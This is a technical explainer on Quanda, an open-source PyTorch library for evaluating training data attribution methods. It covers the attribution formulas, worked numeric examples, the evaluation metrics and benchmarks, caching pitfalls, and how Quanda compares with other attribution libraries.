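# Quanda: a toolkit for evaluating training data attribution methods

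## Training data attribution and the methods Quanda wraps

Quanda is an open-source Python library for evaluating training data attribution (TDA) methods. A TDA method assigns each training example a score for its contribution to a model's output on a given input. When an image classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", a TDA method gives every image in the training set a score, and the images with the highest scores are the ones that supposedly contributed most to the label. Older explanation methods for neural networks mostly highlight parts of the input instead, such as the pixels around the gazelle's horns.

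Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, presented the library, which runs on the deep learning framework PyTorch. The group works at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, and at partner institutions in Berlin and Potsdam. Besides explaining single predictions, researchers use TDA to debug models, to choose training data and to trace a fact in a language model's output back to its source, among other uses listed on the documentation page *What is Training Data Attribution?*

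The formal definition is short. Take a training set $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, where each $z_i$ pairs an input with its target (for a classifier, an image with its label), and a test example $z$. A TDA method is a function

$$\tau : Z \times Z^n \to \mathbb{R}^n$$

that takes the test example and the training set and returns $n$ real numbers, one attribution score per training example. Nothing in this definition settles what a score is supposed to measure, and most of the disagreement between methods comes from there.

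### Leave-one-out retraining

A model has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss $L(z, \theta)$, which measures how wrong its output is on an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

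The most direct way to measure a training example's importance is leave-one-out retraining, in which one trains the model on all the data, trains it again without $z_i$, and compares the two losses on the test example. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) define the true influence as the loss without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive value means that the example helped. Quanda's formulas use the same sign convention. A positive score means that the training example lowered the test loss or raised the output being explained, and a negative score means the opposite.

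Scoring a training set of 50,000 images by leave-one-out retraining takes 50,000 extra training runs. Training also has random elements, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different models, and this variation can hide the effect of removing one image. Bareeva and colleagues cite evidence that noise dominates leave-one-out results in practical deep learning. Their 2024 paper covers five families of methods that need less computation, only some of which try to approximate leave-one-out retraining.

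### Similarity of hidden representations

The cheapest family compares what the network computes internally. Let $h(z)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the final linear layer turns them into class scores. Then

$$\tau_{\text{SIM}}(z, D)_i = \sigma(h(z), h(z_i)),$$

where $\sigma$ is a similarity measure such as the dot product or the cosine. The method needs one forward pass per training example and no gradients at all. It assumes that examples which lie close together in the hidden layer are the ones that matter to each other's predictions.

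That assumption is incomplete because the formula includes neither the label of $z_i$ nor the loss. Two identical training images get the same score even if one is labelled wrongly. The choice of $\sigma$ also matters. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Kazuaki Hanawa and colleagues ran several measures through basic checks, such as whether the scores change when the model's parameters are randomized. Some measures failed. The cosine between gradients, which differs from the hidden-layer similarity above, performed best.

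### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced retraining with calculus. Suppose that the training loss counts $z_i$ a little more heavily, by a weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters then shift, and a classical result from robust statistics gives the rate of the shift as $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing the example amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the test gradient gives the predicted change in test loss, and without the constant $1/n$ this is the score in the Quanda paper:

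$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z, D)_i = \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta).$$

Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example rather than removing it. Under their convention, a helpful example has a negative score, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Anyone who moves scores between codebases without checking the sign convention may find the most helpful examples at the wrong end of the list.

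The inverse Hessian distinguishes this score from a plain comparison of gradients. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where the total loss curves steeply, removing one example moves the parameters little. They tested the Hessian's effect on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, the score rated every training image with the test image's label as helpful, although many of the harmful images shared that label.

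The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a loss that is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and twice differentiable. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted stably. Koh and Liang used damping on a convolutional network that had not converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and Zhu and Cangelosi review later work that found discrepancies between influence estimates and the results of retraining in deep networks.

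The main cost is the Hessian. For $p$ parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, and at ten million parameters the table has $10^{14}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using an iterative approximation, which is slow. Schioppa and colleagues sped things up with Arnoldi iteration, a standard technique from numerical linear algebra:

1. Start from a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian repeatedly. This takes only Hessian-vector products, which software can compute without building the table.
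2. From the resulting vectors, extract the directions in which the loss curves most (the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues) and keep a small number of them.
3. Project every gradient onto those directions. There the Hessian is diagonal, so inverting it means dividing each coordinate by its eigenvalue.

The first two steps run once, and all later queries reuse their results. Schioppa and colleagues report that the method was three to four orders of magnitude faster than the older iterative procedure, and they ran it on Transformers with up to 300 million parameters. The 2024 version of Quanda wraps the implementation from Captum, a general interpretability library for PyTorch.

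When the test example and the training example are the same, the formula gives the example's self-influence, which is its attribution score for the model's output on itself. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find labelling errors. The rest of the data offers little support for a wrong label, so the model's loss on a mislabelled email depends heavily on whether that email is in the training set. They flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, and checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. Other TDA methods define self-influence in the same way, but it is useless under cosine similarity because every example scores 1 against itself.

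### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that tracks the training run without changing the training set. In the idealized version, each training step uses one example, and the score of $z_i$ is the total reduction in loss on the test example over all the steps that used $z_i$. Summed over the training set, these scores exactly equal the drop in test loss from the start of training to the end.

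Recording this would require knowing the test example before training begins. For small steps, however, the drop is close to the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, which gives

$$\tau_{\text{TracIn}}(z, D)_i = \sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the parameters and learning rate at time $t$, and the sum runs over the times when training used $z_i$. A positive product means that a step which reduces the loss on the training example also reduces it on the test example. Garima and colleagues compared this approximation with the actual change in loss per step on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978.

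There is no Hessian and no requirement that training has converged. The formula does assume plain gradient descent with small steps, so other optimizers call for a changed derivation. The cost lies in storage and repetition, since the full sum needs the parameters at every step. Quanda's 2024 version wraps three reductions from Captum:

- TracInCP sums over a few saved checkpoints only.
- TracInCPFast also restricts the gradients to the final layer.
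- TracInCPFastRandProj goes further and compresses those gradients by random projection, that is, by multiplying them with a random matrix that shortens them while roughly preserving their dot products.

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, Garima and colleagues found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learns different classes at different times. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are tiny by then, yet public models usually come with only the last one.

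Garima and colleagues argue that tracing training steps works better than removing examples when the data contain duplicates. Deleting one of two identical images changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both a score near zero even if the pair together shaped the prediction. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that TracIn avoids giving duplicates identical scores, but this is true only when TracIn follows the full training path. TracInCP evaluates both copies at the same checkpoints, where their gradients are equal, so it gives them the same score.

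### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, took the final layer apart. Suppose that training includes an L2 penalty on the weights of that layer, $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares, and that it has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. At such a point the pull of the penalty and the pull of the data cancel, so one can solve for the weights and write them as a weighted sum of the training examples' hidden features. The model's output on a test example then splits into one term per training example. In the Quanda paper the term is

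$$\tau_{\text{RP}}(z, D)_i = -\frac{\partial L(z_i, \theta)}{\partial f(z_i)} \, h(z_i)^\top h(z),$$

where $f(z_i)$ is the model's output before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities.

This score is hidden-layer similarity multiplied by a weight. With the usual classification loss, the weight is near zero for a training example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence, so an example scores high only if it is both similar and hard to fit. Yeh and colleagues also multiply by $1/(2\lambda n)$, which the Quanda formula omits. Omitting it doesn't change the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the model's output.

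Most models that people want to explain were not trained to an exact stationary point with this penalty, so Yeh and colleagues refit the final layer with the penalty to reproduce the given model's outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network this took less than a minute, and the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, and that the method has no clear way to capture influence through the lower layers. Representer points explain a class score, whereas TracIn explains a loss, so their signs can differ. If the model misclassifies the test example, a training example that supports the wrong class has a positive representer value and a negative TracIn score.

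### TRAK

TRAK, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, is a return to the counterfactual question of what the model would have done after training on different data. It starts by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the trained parameters. The approximation is linear in the parameters, with gradients in the place of inputs, and for a two-class problem this turns the network into a logistic regression. Statisticians have long had a good closed-form estimate of leave-one-out effects for logistic regression, and TRAK applies a simplified version of it:

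$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(z, D) = \nabla_\theta f(z)^\top (G^\top G)^{-1} G^\top Q.$$

Here $G$ contains the output gradients $\nabla_\theta f(z_i)$ of all training examples, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct label of $z_i$. Examples that the model has learned with confidence therefore receive little weight. With more than two classes, the method uses the log-odds of the correct class in place of $f$.

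The Quanda paper wrongly describes the gradients as the columns of $G$. The test gradient has $p$ entries, so $G^\top G$ must be $p \times p$, which means $G$ must be an $n \times p$ matrix with one gradient per row. Park and colleagues stack the gradients this way. The error is harmless in practice because Quanda wraps their official code.

Inverting a $p \times p$ matrix is as infeasible for TRAK as it is for influence functions, so TRAK first uses random projection to reduce each gradient from $p$ numbers to a much smaller $k$. Although the two methods are derived differently, Park and colleagues point out that TRAK's formula also follows from an influence function with a common approximation to the Hessian.

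Training is also random, and no training example can explain a difference that comes from the random seed. Park and colleagues therefore average TRAK over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Training these models takes most of the compute. Quanda's 2024 version does post-hoc attribution, which explains one already trained model, so it runs TRAK on that model alone. Quanda's developers acknowledge that this lowers the quality of the scores.

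### Wrappers added since 2024

Quanda's current documentation, *Explainer Wrappers*, lists wrappers for two libraries beyond the five families' original implementations, Kronfluence and Dattri. Most of the added methods are influence functions that handle the Hessian differently, and two compare gradients directly, by dot product and by cosine. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source implementations of three newer methods, MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, in *Bergson*. None of the three is on Quanda's list.

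### Two gradients, several rankings

The methods can give different results even for a model with two parameters. Suppose the gradient of the test loss is $(1, 2)$, and training examples A and B have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so the training loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first.

| Score | A | B | Higher score |
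|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Influence function | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.45 | 0.89 | B |
| Influence function, largest eigenvalue only | 0 | 0.5 | B |

The dot product is TracIn with a single checkpoint and a learning rate of 1. It gives $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 = 2$ for A and $1 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 = 2$ for B. The influence function also divides the second coordinate by 4, which leaves A at 2 and reduces B to 0.5. With 100 training examples, removing A would raise the test loss by about 0.02 and removing B by about 0.005, because the rest of the data constrains the second parameter more. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients and scores B higher, because B's gradient is closer in direction to the test gradient.

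The last row shows that the Arnoldi method keeps the largest eigenvalues, even though these contribute least to an inverse. Keeping only the eigenvalue 4 removes the first parameter, and A with it. An example with only two parameters exaggerates the problem. Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training mostly moves along the high-curvature directions, and that errors in the estimated Hessian matter most in the flat directions. By their analysis, the variance from such errors grows with the inverse square of the eigenvalue, so here it would be sixteen times as large along the first parameter as along the second.

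The first three rows are all correct because they answer different questions. A matters more if the question is what removing an example would do. A and B are equal if it is how much a training step on each would lower the test loss, and B comes first if it is which example resembles the test case in its effect on the model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) connect the choice of question to what the investigator has access to. An investigator who can rerun the training can measure what an example contributed, but one who has only the finished model has to settle for sensitivity, which is how the model would change if training continued without the example. By that standard, plain gradient products were sometimes very accurate at first but got worse as the further training went on, while influence functions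 were steadier but never matched the gradient products' best accuracy. The best method for a given question can therefore depend on how long the test continues training.

This makes it hard to choose one correct test for all five families. Comparison with retrained models, as in the linear datamodeling score, suits influence functions and TRAK because they are designed to predict the results of retraining. It is less obviously fair to a similarity measure. Researchers have mostly devised tests alongside their own methods, and each test has its own assumptions and implementation details. Bareeva and colleagues say that the findings of separate studies are often not directly comparable as a result.

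## How the library is built: explainers, metrics and benchmarks

Bareeva and colleagues wrote Quanda so that researchers could compare attribution methods using the same model, data and scoring code. Dilyara Bareeva and Galip Ümit Yolcu contributed equally to the paper, with co-authors Anna Hedström, Niklas Schmolenski, Thomas Wiegand, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin. They posted it in October 2024. According to Bareeva's *publications* page, it appeared that December in the Second NeurIPS Workshop on Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB), which is listed on NeurIPS's *Contributed talks* page for 14 December.

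Quanda is modeled on two earlier libraries, Quantus (2023) and OpenXAI (2022), which did the same job for feature attribution, the kind of explanation that highlights parts of the input. Both brought together tests from separate papers and added benchmarks. Four of Quanda's seven authors also worked on Quantus.

Quanda users work with three kinds of object. An explainer produces attribution scores, a metric turns them into a quality score, and a benchmark supplies the model and data and runs the other two.

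### Explainers

An `Explainer` combines a TDA method with a trained model and its training set. Creating the object does the slow preparation, which for an influence function includes approximating the Hessian. The `explain` method then takes a batch of test inputs and, for each one, the class whose score it should explain. It returns a table with one row per test input and one column per training example.

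The columns must follow the order of the training set, because only its position links a score to a training example. A custom explainer that read the training data in shuffled order would return a table of the right shape with scores in the wrong columns, and no error would appear. Otherwise, a new explainer needs only a constructor and its own version of `explain`, according to Quanda's *Quickstart*.

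The class also has a `self_influence` method, which is useful for finding wrong labels. By default, it explains every training example as if it were a test input, then keeps only the diagonal of the resulting training-by-training table. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, this means computing 3.6 billion scores and using 60,000 of them. Many methods need less computation. If the score is a dot product of gradients, for example, self-influence is the squared length of the example's own gradient, so one gradient per example is enough. Wrappers can replace the default with a routine like this, as the 2024 version did for Arnoldi influence functions by calling Captum's own code.

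### Metrics, and class detection from start to finish

A `Metric` collects results batch by batch through its `update` method, and `compute` returns the final score. This saves memory because many metrics need only a small part of each row in the full table of attribution scores, which has 600 million entries for 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images. Users can update the metric while the explainer is running, or feed it scores computed earlier.

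Class detection is the easiest metric to follow. Kazuaki Hanawa and colleagues used it in their study of similarity measures. It rests on the intuition that training examples of the same class are more likely to help the model reach a correct decision. The score is the share of test inputs whose top-ranked training example has the right class. For $m$ test inputs $z'_1, \dots, z'_m$ with labels $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$,

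$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\, y_{i(j)} = y'_j \,\right], \qquad i(j) = \arg\max_i \tau(z'_j, D)_i,$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Bareeva and colleagues give a code example with TRAK as the explainer. For each batch, it runs as follows:

1. The model predicts a label for each test image.
2. `explain` scores every training example for those predictions.
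3. `update` finds the highest score in each row, looks up the label of that training example and compares it with the test image's label.

After the last batch, `compute` returns the share of matches. (The printed code needs two small repairs before it runs: the loop lacks its counter, and the name of the training set has a typo.)

Suppose that the training set contains two cats and two dogs, and that an explainer gives these scores for three test images:

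| Test image | Model's label | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Top example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | cat |
| 2 | dog | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | dog |
| 3 | cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | dog |

Two of the three top examples match the model's label, so the score is 0.67. But if image 3 shows a dog that the model mistook for a cat, all three match the true labels and the score becomes 1. Bareeva and colleagues define the metric in terms of the "correct class", but their code passes in the predicted labels. Predicted labels seem better for explaining what the model did, including its mistakes. Two class detection scores are comparable only if both were computed with the same kind of label.

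They also need a baseline. An explainer that gives random scores picks a training example at random, so with $C$ equally common classes in the training set it is right about $1/C$ of the time. (If the classes are unequal, the chance level is each class's share of the training set times its share of the test set, summed over all classes.) A score of 0.6 is far above chance on MNIST, which has ten classes, but close to chance on QNLI, a text dataset with two classes in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Quanda includes a random explainer, so users can measure the chance level directly.

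Even a perfect score on class detection is weak evidence that a method reflects the model's behaviour. A method that gave 1 to every training example of the predicted class and 0 to the rest would score perfectly without using the model's internals. Koh and Liang's influence score without the Hessian, a real method, would also do well, because it wrongly rated every training image with the test image's label as helpful. A low score is more informative, at least for similarity measures, since a method that fails to find an example of the same class has probably not found a similar one.

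### Benchmarks

Class detection needs only ordinary labels, so anyone with a classifier and its training data can run it. Other metrics need information that users rarely have, such as which images contain a shortcut or which labels are wrong, since users would probably have corrected any labels they knew were wrong.

A `Benchmark` solves this by deliberately introducing the flaw. In the MNIST example in Quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial*, some images of the digit 0 have a white 8-by-8-pixel box at a fixed position. A small network trained on these data has learned to classify images with the box as 0. The benchmark includes a list of the altered training images, so the metric can check whether they rank high when the network is relying on the box. The benchmark must also include the network, because a model trained without the box would not have learned to rely on it.

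A benchmark therefore combines a model architecture, trained weights, training and test data, and a metric with its settings. Its `evaluate` method takes the explainer's class and settings rather than a finished explainer, because the benchmark provides the model and the training set. The method creates the explainer, generates the scores and passes them to the metric, so the class detection procedure above becomes a single call. Class detection needs no planted flaw in the data, so the benchmark's advantage there is that two research groups can test their methods on exactly the same trained model.

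The `max_eval_n` option limits the number of test inputs. The Quickstart examples set it to 16, which is enough to check that the code runs. But with 16 inputs, a single match changes a class detection score by about 0.06, so small differences between methods aren't meaningful.

### Caching

Computing attributions is usually the step that takes the most computation, so Quanda can save and reuse them. The 2026 documentation describes an `explain` method for benchmarks, which computes the attributions once and writes them to disk, where later calls to `evaluate` can read them. The library finds the right file using a key made up of the benchmark's name, the explainer's class name, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the explainer's settings, and the settings that select the test inputs.

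Several benchmarks can share one set of saved scores. For example, class detection and the LDS can use the same model and data. If the user gives both the same `explanations_group`, the group's name replaces the benchmark's name in the key, so the explainer needs to run only once.

Quanda's developers warn that mismatched inputs in a shared group will "silently corrupt results". This happens because the key contains no fingerprint of the model's weights or the data. Only the benchmark's name distinguishes them, and grouping removes that name from the key. Suppose a user groups an ordinary MNIST benchmark with one whose model learned from wrong labels. Both have the same number of training images, so the saved table fits either. The second benchmark then scores explanations of the wrong model, and the result can look normal.

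Explainers have a separate cache for their intermediate results, with a similar risk. This cache depends on a folder and a model name that the user chooses, so two experiments with the same folder and name may load each other's results. Users can turn off this reuse.

The LDS has a third cache, which holds the outputs of extra models. Each ready-made LDS benchmark comes with 100 of these models, trained on different subsets of the data, and has to run them all on the test inputs. Their outputs do not depend on the explainer, so Quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page recommends computing them once and reusing them for every method.

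### Changes since 2024

The 2024 paper is no longer a reliable guide to the library's interface. It describes a tool mainly for image classification, with plans to extend it to language. Quanda's 2026 documentation also covers text classifiers and a language model.

| | 2024 paper and version 0.0.2 | 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a benchmark from existing parts | `assemble` | `from_config` |
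| Preparing the data and training a model | `generate` | `train` |
| Fetching a ready-made benchmark | `download` | `load_pretrained` |
| Explainer wrappers | 7 | 18 |
| Metrics | 8 | 11 |
| Ready-made benchmarks | 7, all on MNIST | 33, on images and text |

The methods in the first three rows are only rough equivalents, because the newer ones read most of their settings from a configuration file. Some argument names have also changed, so old scripts need editing. The three new metrics are for fact tracing, which means finding the training texts that led a language model to output a particular fact.

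Of the 33 ready-made benchmarks, 24 use images, with eight each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AWA2 (a collection of animal photographs). Another six use QNLI with the language model BERT, and three test fact tracing with GPT-2. None uses Tiny ImageNet, the dataset in the 2024 paper's experiment.

Of Quanda's eleven new wrappers, ten are for dattri and one is for Kronfluence, a library for scalable influence functions such as EK-FAC. Four methods (Arnoldi influence functions, EK-FAC, TracInCP and TRAK) now have wrappers around two implementations each, so users can check how much of a method's score comes from the code rather than the method.

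Installation is likely to confuse users. On 23 May 2026, PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, still offered Quanda version 0.0.2, which has the old interface and the seven MNIST benchmarks. In the current Quickstart, users install from a copy of the source code instead. Anyone who installs from PyPI should check the version before following the newer instructions, and researchers should report which version produced their published results.

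### Other libraries

Several other libraries compute attribution scores, but most of them exist for a different purpose. Captum covers interpretability in general and includes a few TDA methods, but no tools for evaluating them. Influenciæ is closer to Quanda in scope, but it runs on a different deep learning framework, TensorFlow, and its only benchmark is for finding mislabelled images. pyDVL is for data valuation, which estimates how valuable each training example is to a model. It has no benchmarks. Besides influence functions, it offers game-theoretic methods, which typically retrain the model on many subsets of the data.

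The library most similar to Quanda is dattri, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in the same week of October 2024. It is meant for people who develop attribution methods as well as those who use them. It has its own implementations of the methods rather than wrapping existing code, and it offers their building blocks, such as Hessian-vector products and random projection, as separate functions. Its benchmarks included text and music generation from the start, while Quanda's did not. Its range of metrics is narrower. Two compare scores with retrained models and one measures the detection of wrong labels, whereas Quanda also has sanity checks and tests such as class detection. Quanda now wraps dattri's methods, so a researcher can compute scores with dattri and evaluate them with Quanda.

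Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues presented in a June 2026 paper, is for language models with billions of parameters. It can save the training examples' gradients to disk, so that new questions about the model's behaviour do not require another pass over the training data. When the gradients would take too much space, it can instead process the training data once for a fixed set of questions and keep only the scores. Its built-in evaluations are the LDS and, for models too large to retrain many times, a fact-tracing test on synthetic data.

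Quanda has no wrapper for Bergson. A user could write one, but Quanda's interface requires a score for every training example, and Bergson's searches return only the most and least influential ones. The wrapper would therefore have to use Bergson's full scoring mode, and for a large training corpus each row of the score table would be very long.

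## What the metrics measure and what they miss

Quanda has several kinds of metric, partly because the most direct test of an attribution method takes too much compute to run everywhere. Quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* divides the metrics into three groups. Ground truth metrics compare attribution scores with the results of counterfactual retraining, or retraining the model on altered data. Downstream metrics measure how useful the scores are for a practical task, such as finding wrong labels. Heuristics check for properties that any sensible method should have. The 2024 version had one ground truth metric, four downstream metrics and three heuristics. The fact-tracing metrics added since are all downstream.

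### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) together with TRAK, and it is Quanda's only ground truth metric. For a test example $z$, it works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $D'_1, \dots, D'_m$ of the training set.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the test example, $f(z; D'_j)$.
3. Predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
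4. Compute the Spearman correlation $\rho$, which compares two rankings, between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

In symbols,

$$g_\tau(z, D'_j) = \sum_{i:\, z_i \in D'_j} \tau(z, D)_i, \qquad \text{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\big(\{g_\tau(z, D'_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \{f(z; D'_j)\}_{j=1}^m\big),$$

and the final score is the average over the test examples. Suppose that four training examples A, B, C and D have attribution scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, and that there are four subsets of two examples each:

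| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| A, C | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, B | 6 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2 / (4 \times 15) = 0.8$.

The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Doubling every attribution score doesn't change it, nor does adding a constant to every score if the subsets are the same size. The LDS therefore can't show whether a method predicts changes of the right magnitude. Reversing the signs of the scores would turn an LDS of 0.8 into −0.8, so a strongly negative LDS probably means someone mixed up the sign convention.

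Adding the scores also assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. Duplicates break this assumption because one copy can have as much effect as both together, and then no pair of scores for the two copies gives the right sum for every subset.

The main drawback of LDS is the number of models it requires. A user of a published LDS benchmark downloads 101 checkpoints, one for the main model and 100 for the retrained models. Anyone who wants the LDS for their own model has to train the other 100. Quanda's developers call it the library's most computationally demanding benchmark and provide a way to spread the training over many machines.

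### Noise in the retrained models

Random variation between training runs affects the LDS, as it does leave-one-out retraining. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the LDS. They split the output of a retrained model into the average over all seeds, which depends only on the subset, and random noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the average across subsets. If one trains $R$ models per subset and averages their outputs, the Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation between values rather than ranks) becomes

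$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. More subsets do not help, because the noise affects all of them.

Quanda's published benchmarks use one model per subset, so $R = 1$. The table shows how a true correlation of 0.40 would change at the median $\lambda$ that Vary and colleagues measured in three settings.

| Model and dataset | Median $\lambda$ | One model per subset | Five models per subset |
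|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Quanda has LDS benchmarks for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and BERT on QNLI, but its training settings may differ, so these figures are only illustrative. They are also Pearson correlations, whereas Quanda uses Spearman. The two differed by at most about 0.02 in Vary and colleagues' experiments.

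The noise makes it misleading to compare LDS values across datasets. A method with 0.19 on CIFAR-10 may be as good as one with 0.37 on QNLI. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because $\lambda$ depends on the retrained models, not the attribution method. For any one test example, the noise shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor. But this also shrinks the gaps between methods, and smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance.

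Vary and colleagues propose a correction that needs at least two models per subset. They estimate the noise variance from the spread between models trained on the same subset. They then subtract the noise's share from the total variance of the outputs and use the remaining variance to compute the correlation, which estimates its noise-free value. On CIFAR-10, using the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds without it. Quanda's users can't apply the correction to the published benchmarks without training a second set of 100 models.

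Using a finite number of subsets also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero, but this matters much less for Quanda. The formula of Vary and colleagues implies that a true score of 0.40 would be underestimated by about 0.004 with 100 subsets and by nearly 0.08 with four.

Even without noise, the LDS would have another limitation. In Quanda, the attributions explain one trained model, but the LDS uses the outputs of 100 others. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, point out that the LDS therefore tests how well a method explains a training procedure, not one particular model. TracIn is designed for a different question, since it follows a single training run. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also used TRAK to attribute the outputs of GPT-2 models fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Scores computed from a fine-tuned model had an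 LDS of 0.161, while scores from the original GPT-2, without that fine-tuning, had 0.182. Scores can thus have a relatively good LDS even if they come from a model that has learned nothing from the data in question.

### Finding wrong labels

For mislabelled-data detection, Quanda uses a training set with some deliberately wrong labels. It ranks the training examples by self-influence, highest first, and checks them in that order against the list of changed labels. The score is the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of the data checked.

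If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the area under the curve can range from $p/2$ to $1 - p/2$. With 30% wrong labels, a perfect ordering puts all of them in the first 30% of the data, so the curve rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there, which gives an area of 0.85. The worst ordering puts them all at the end and gets 0.15, and a random ordering gets about 0.5.

Quanda's 2026 documentation lists the output range as 0 to 1 and describes the score as the area under this curve. Neither the documentation nor the 2024 paper mentions any rescaling, so users should assume that they are looking at the raw area $A$. A simple conversion is

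$$\frac{A - p/2}{1 - p},$$

which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. If that probability is 0.8, the raw area is 0.71 with 30% wrong labels but 0.77 with 10%, although the ordering is equally good. Zhang and colleagues report the converted measure (the area under the ROC curve), so their figures are not directly comparable with raw areas.

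The usual version of the test gives little evidence of how well a method explains new inputs, because it uses only each training example's score for itself (its self-influence). A method could get those scores right and still rank training examples badly for test images. The design also puts some methods at a disadvantage. If a similarity method uses the dot product of hidden features, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its feature vector, which its label affects only indirectly, through training.

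The ranking can also come from attributions for test inputs. Bareeva and colleagues describe aggregators that combine a training example's scores over many test inputs into one number. This uses more of what the method produces, but the choice of aggregator affects the result. For instance, if the scores are simply summed, a training example that strongly helps some predictions and strongly harms others could have a total near zero.

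### Subclasses, shortcuts and mixed datasets

Subclass detection is harder to pass than class detection, because a method can't pass just by ranking examples of the predicted class highest. The benchmark merges several classes into one, for example all cat breeds into "cat", and trains the model on the merged labels. The metric then counts how often the top-ranked training example belongs to the same original class as the test input. If the benchmark merged the ten MNIST digits into five pairs, a method that used only the merged label would score about 0.5.

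The test assumes that the model still handles the original classes differently. Bareeva and colleagues state this assumption, but it may not hold. A model can learn to separate cats from dogs without distinguishing a Persian from a Siamese. If it treats the two breeds alike, a method that mixes them up would score poorly even though it describes the model correctly. Conversely, a method that compared raw pixels and ignored the model could score well on MNIST, where images of the same digit look alike.

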